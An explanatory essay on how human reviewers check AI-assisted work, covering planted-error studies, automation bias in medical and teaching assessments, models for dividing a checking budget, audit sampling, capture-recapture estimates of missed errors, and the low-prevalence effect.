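A reviewer who uses an assistant has to judge the help as well as the original work. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* by planting errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and explanation for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

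To plant errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, participants caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

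How likely an objection is to be justified depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In this test, a quarter of the scores were planted errors, and about 59% of the objections were justified. If the assistant were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, only 19% of objections would be justified.

Participants revised 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But participants scored each video before seeing the AI's assessment, so someone who had given a fair score and then disagreed with a planted error had no reason to revise it. Of the revisions made after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards it.

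The AI's genuine assessments seemed to help. On scores without planted errors, participants' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when measured against the experts' blind consensus.

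In one case, the AI flagged an error that all 12 participants had missed. A biology video placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. One participant commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge the explanation. Pointing out the error and supplying a source would help most in situations like this.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people follow an AI's answer too readily, an obvious remedy is to make them give their own first. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested this on 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Half saw the advice before answering, while the others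 answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had chosen its advice themselves. The advice was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one being played, as a further sign that something was wrong.

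Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Making a judgment before seeing the advice did not prevent the drop. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The initial answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so they could still do the task, but they gave up some of their correct answers after seeing the advice.

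Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system, since their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in it. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the system's decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed it.

The last block is an extreme case because the advice was always wrong. No ordinary assistant behaves like this, and a reviewer would do better to reverse the advice every time. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people about the heart sounds themselves. But combined accuracy was already below the unaided level when the system was right 50% or 60% of the time, so the problem wasn't confined to the last block.

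Participants in the teaching-video study also made their own judgments first, and they seldom shifted them towards the planted errors. They had been told to verify the assistant's work rather than copy it, and the researchers had kept only errors that people could confirm from the video. The physicians, by contrast, had heard that their assistant was almost always right, and they could consult only the same recording.

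### Why the results conflict

The assistant's error rate could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose help raises human accuracy by *g* when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, overall accuracy changes by

$$a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

For the candidate answers tested by Shi and colleagues, the help added 7.3 points when the AI was right (*g*) and took away 16.1 when it was wrong (*l*). At those values, the help raises the average only if the AI is right more than 69% of the time. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, partly because the researchers had looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%.

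The court assistant's accuracy ranged from 87% to 98%, depending on the requirement, and averaged about 93%. With the same *g* and *l*, an assistant that accurate would raise overall accuracy by nearly six points, close to the 5.3 points that Worledge and colleagues measured. This is only an illustration, since *g* and *l* would differ in another task, but it shows that people could treat an assistant's advice the same way in both studies and still benefit in only one.

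Average results can improve without people correcting more of the AI's errors. A court that wants accurate decisions can accept losing some corrections if the assistant prevents more mistakes than it causes, but a developer who employs people specifically to catch a model's errors can't.

The usefulness of AI help also depends on whether reviewers can check it against the evidence. A law student can check a quoted payment date against its source page in a few seconds. Someone deciding whether a message is deceptive has no source page to check, so the model's rationale is only another opinion to weigh. A physician can replay a heart sound, but if she couldn't hear a murmur the first time, being told it is there doesn't make it audible.

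How much reviewers gain also depends on their skill. The quotations helped raters who were new to fact-checking, but not the same pool after more practice. The law students were new to debt cases, so accuracy might improve less for experienced court staff. They might still save time by not searching 55 pages.

The effect of combining a verdict with evidence is harder to assess. In the fact-checking study, adding verdicts and reasoning to the quotations made people follow more of the AI's errors. In the court study, students saw a verdict, an explanation and quotations together and still did well, but their assistant was wrong much less often. Worledge and colleagues had no group that saw only the quotations, so it remains possible that students would have caught more of the assistant's errors without the verdict and explanation.

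## Dividing a limited checking budget

With or without an AI assistant, a reviewer usually runs out of time before she has checked everything in an answer. To divide that time sensibly, she needs a rough idea of what checking for each kind of error is worth:

$$\text{expected loss averted}=p\times c\times d(t)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer contains the error, *c* is the harm if nobody catches it, and *d*(*t*) is the chance that *t* seconds of checking reveal it. If fixing the error also takes work, *c* is the harm from missing it minus the effort of fixing it.

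The chance of detection usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a curve from the mathematics of search:

$$d(t)=1-e^{-t/\kappa}$$

The constant κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer who searches for κ seconds has a 63% chance of finding it, and one who searches three times as long has a 95% chance. The curve describes a steady search by someone with no idea where the error is.

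After *t* seconds, one more second is worth about

$$\frac{p\,c}{\kappa}\,e^{-t/\kappa}$$

A reviewer should move a second from checking format to checking facts if that second would prevent more expected loss when spent on facts. She can keep improving the split this way until the last second spent on each kind of error she checks prevents the same expected loss. She should spend no time on a kind of error if even the first second would prevent less expected loss than the last second spent elsewhere.

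### An example with 300 seconds

Suppose a reviewer has 300 seconds for an answer about the Suez Canal, with invented numbers for the errors. Format errors have a probability of 0.2, cost 1 unit and take 10 seconds to find on average. Factual errors have a probability of 0.3, cost 10 units and take 120 seconds. If she spends *t* seconds on format, the best split satisfies

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{10}\,e^{-t/10}=\frac{0.3\times10}{120}\,e^{-(300-t)/120}$$

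The reviewer does best by spending about 21 seconds on format and 279 on facts, which averts 2.88 of the 3.2 units of expected loss. An equal split averts only 2.34, less than the 2.75 she would avert by ignoring format altogether. After 21 seconds she has an 88% chance of finding a format error, so the other 129 seconds that an equal split gives to format achieve very little.

Even the best split leaves 0.29 units of expected loss from factual errors and 0.02 from format errors. With these curves, the remaining loss for each kind of error is proportional to its κ, so errors that are slow to find should account for most of what gets through. A reviewer who misses more false dates than broken lists may still have divided her time well.

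Changing the inputs shows when format deserves more time.

| Change to the example | Seconds on format | Seconds on facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 279 |
| Factual errors take 1,200 seconds to find | 23 | 277 |
| A format error costs 10 units | 42 | 258 |
| Factual errors take 30 seconds to find | 63 | 237 |
| Factual errors are 100 times rarer | 64 | 236 |
| A format error costs 10 units and takes 60 seconds to find | 112 | 188 |

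Format gets the most time when its errors are both serious and slow to find, as when someone has to inspect every page of a long file for faults like the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs. If facts take ten times as long to check, the split barely changes, but the loss prevented falls from 2.88 units to 0.80. Supplying evidence helps far more than dividing the time differently. If a source beside each claim cuts the search to 30 seconds, the reviewer prevents nearly all the loss and has more time for format.

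Spending more time rereading a document doesn't help a reviewer find some errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document shows that an important case is missing, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research. If she only rereads the document, *d* stays near zero.

### Estimating how common errors are

A manager can estimate *p* by having someone thoroughly audit a random sample of answers, however good they look. Even if every audited answer is clean, some of the others may contain errors. When a share *q* of all answers contain an error, the chance that *k* audits all come back clean is $(1-q)^k$, which falls to 5% when *k* is about 3/*q*. Sixty clean audits therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 5%.

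Lijo uses this rule to work out when a reviewer can stop checking altogether. Suppose a missed error wastes ten hours of work, while finding one takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten minutes. Checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and establishing that the rate is this low takes 352 audits on the same kind of task, none of which find an error.

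In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate *p* tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the time later lost to missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7. Lijo tested how underestimating the rate affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs against company filings. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let none through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and a wrong figure survived in nine. The prompt also quantified the effort of checking and the harm from errors, so the result may not apply to people, who seldom have such figures.

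Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80% of them, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of about 5%.

### Estimating how many errors reviewers catch

Planted errors can be used to estimate *d*. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it caught the papers' own mistakes at the same rate, the papers contained about 438 of them.

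A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%, so a manager shouldn't rank reviewers on a test that short.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. Dong and colleagues' 44% catch rate excludes eight of their 34 planted errors, which they dropped partly because some required outside knowledge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which even physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as false statements.

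Airports already use planted errors to manage staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners who spot one that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take more training. A rating project could do the same with false dates, provided it removes them before anyone trains a model on the answers.

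### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Two reviewers can also show how many errors remain, without anyone planting any. Suppose they check the same batch independently. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her catch rate seems to be 50%, and her 15 errors should be half of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{20\times15}{10}=30$$

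Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

This works only if finding an error doesn't make the other reviewer more likely to find it too. Suppose a batch contains 20 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16.4 appear on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, although the true total is 40. The large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough when they have mostly found the same easy errors. If neither can see a certain kind of error, such as an omission, the estimate leaves out all errors of that kind. (Reviewers who specialise in different errors have the opposite problem. Their lists overlap too little, and the estimate is too high.)

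Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found such a blind spot. The best AI system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, but the seven they all missed were omissions. People share blind spots too. All 12 participants in Dong and colleagues' study missed the mistake about DNA copying. Overlap is therefore more useful as a lower estimate of the number of errors than as evidence that few remain.

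### Do reviewers miss rare errors more often?

The formula so far assumes that *d* doesn't depend on *p*, but experiments on visual search suggest that it does. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. They had 20 people search for tools among other objects. Without a way to correct a response, people missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. With a key that reversed the previous response, people missed 4% of common targets and 10% of rare ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of ten.

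Slips can't account for all the misses in later work. Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. In more than half of the misses in the ordinary block, people had never looked directly at the target. Adding more people doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' judgements of blood-cell images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes missed even more. If three people each independently miss 60% of the targets, their majority vote misses about 65%.

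Reviewing text differs from these tasks in ways that could weaken the effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture, while a reviewer may spend minutes on an answer and can go back. People can also recognise a gun by sight, but a false date looks like any other date, so the reviewer may need outside evidence to catch it. Rarity could make her read less and doubt less, but an encyclopaedia should be just as useful when she consults it.

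The evidence from tasks closer to text review is mixed. Jethani, in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, had people judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. They made the fewest mistakes when half the documents were relevant, but their judgments were not significantly worse when only 10% were. Ten percent isn't very rare, though, and a measure of overall quality can hide a shift from false alarms to misses. Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, cites an experiment in which people checking dial settings caught 80.6% of errors when 1.72% of the settings were wrong and about 95% when 21% were. Rarity probably also reduces the catch rate in text, but the drop from 93% to 70% that Wolfe and colleagues found in pictures isn't a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

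As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers could catch a smaller share of them. Planting errors for reviewers to find may help. Becker and colleagues added 50 test pictures with targets to 250 ordinary ones and told participants after each test picture where the target was. Participants then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary pictures, with no clear rise in false alarms. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the test pictures contained only one, they didn't get better at finding the other. By analogy, planting false dates might make raters better at catching false dates without helping them notice invented citations.

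Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted ways to improve detection of rare targets, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen every image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect.

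Epping and colleagues tested two other remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Making half of the feedback images cancerous reduced misses but raised false alarms. When only 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, groups of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people instead gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected using the feedback images, the groups missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A rating project could ask raters how likely a claim is to be false, although nobody in this study judged text.

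### Sending hard items to experts

An expert reviewer costs more per minute than an ordinary one, so a manager should compare how much loss each prevents per dollar. If both could eventually find an error and the expert earns five times as much, her first minute is better value only if she finds such errors more than five times as fast. She may do so for a wrong drug dose, but probably not for a missing header. The expert may be the only useful choice when an ordinary reviewer can't recognise the error at all.

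The manager still has to decide which items to send to experts. Dong and colleagues suggest further review when experts disagree with the AI. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, and those who read abnormally fast as possibly careless. Neither group tested its suggestion as a way to choose items for experts. Looping between the two answers would probably be a better sign of doubt than re-reading, since it was the pattern associated with disagreement.

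Expertise can't settle every hard choice. Two raters may disagree because they like different tones, and an expert's opinion on that is just a third preference. When every rater misses the same false date, there is no disagreement, so a rule that sends disputed answers to an expert won't catch the error.

### Questions about the ends of answers

De Langis and colleagues proposed asking raters comprehension questions about the ends of answers, but did not test this either. For the canal history that gives the wrong date for the nationalisation, the question might be "When did Egypt nationalise the canal, according to the answer?" A rater who replies "1958" passes whether or not she believes the date.

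Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. This feedback didn't make them search more thoroughly, and they kept missing rare targets. Comprehension questions might work better because raters have to answer them. Researchers could test this by planting errors in final paragraphs, randomly assigning some raters to get the questions, and comparing how often each group catches the errors. They should give a third group the same extra time to look up a claim, which may be a better use of that time.

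### Why some checks must stay random

A manager who has estimates of *p* can assign most of the checking to answers that seem risky. But if reviewers check only those answers, they will find errors only where someone already expected them. New estimates based on these findings will make the other answers look safe, whether or not they are.

A better plan gives every answer some chance of being checked. Suppose a project produces 10,000 answers a week and its software flags 2,000 as risky. Reviewers check a random half of the flagged answers and find 100 with errors, which implies about 200 among all the flagged answers. They also check a random 2% of the other 8,000 and find three with errors, which implies about 150. More than 40% of the faulty answers would then be unflagged. Because the estimate of 150 is based on only three errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about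 30 to 440, but the manager would have no estimate without checking some unflagged answers.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, a US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. With perfect flagging, the figures were 21 and 27. The combined plan did not send flagged cases to ordinary review afterwards, so it could miss flagged errors that people had failed to correct. A random sample should therefore also include answers that a reviewer has already flagged, corrected or approved.

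*From Process to Evidence* objects to applying statistical methods to AI-generated legal documents, because a judgement about one document doesn't generalise to another. A lawyer who signs a filing with an invented case in it can't defend herself by citing a low error rate across thousands of filings. She still has to check that filing, and audits can only help her decide which parts to check first. The error rate matters more to a developer who collects thousands of ratings, because it determines how many false answers enter the training data.
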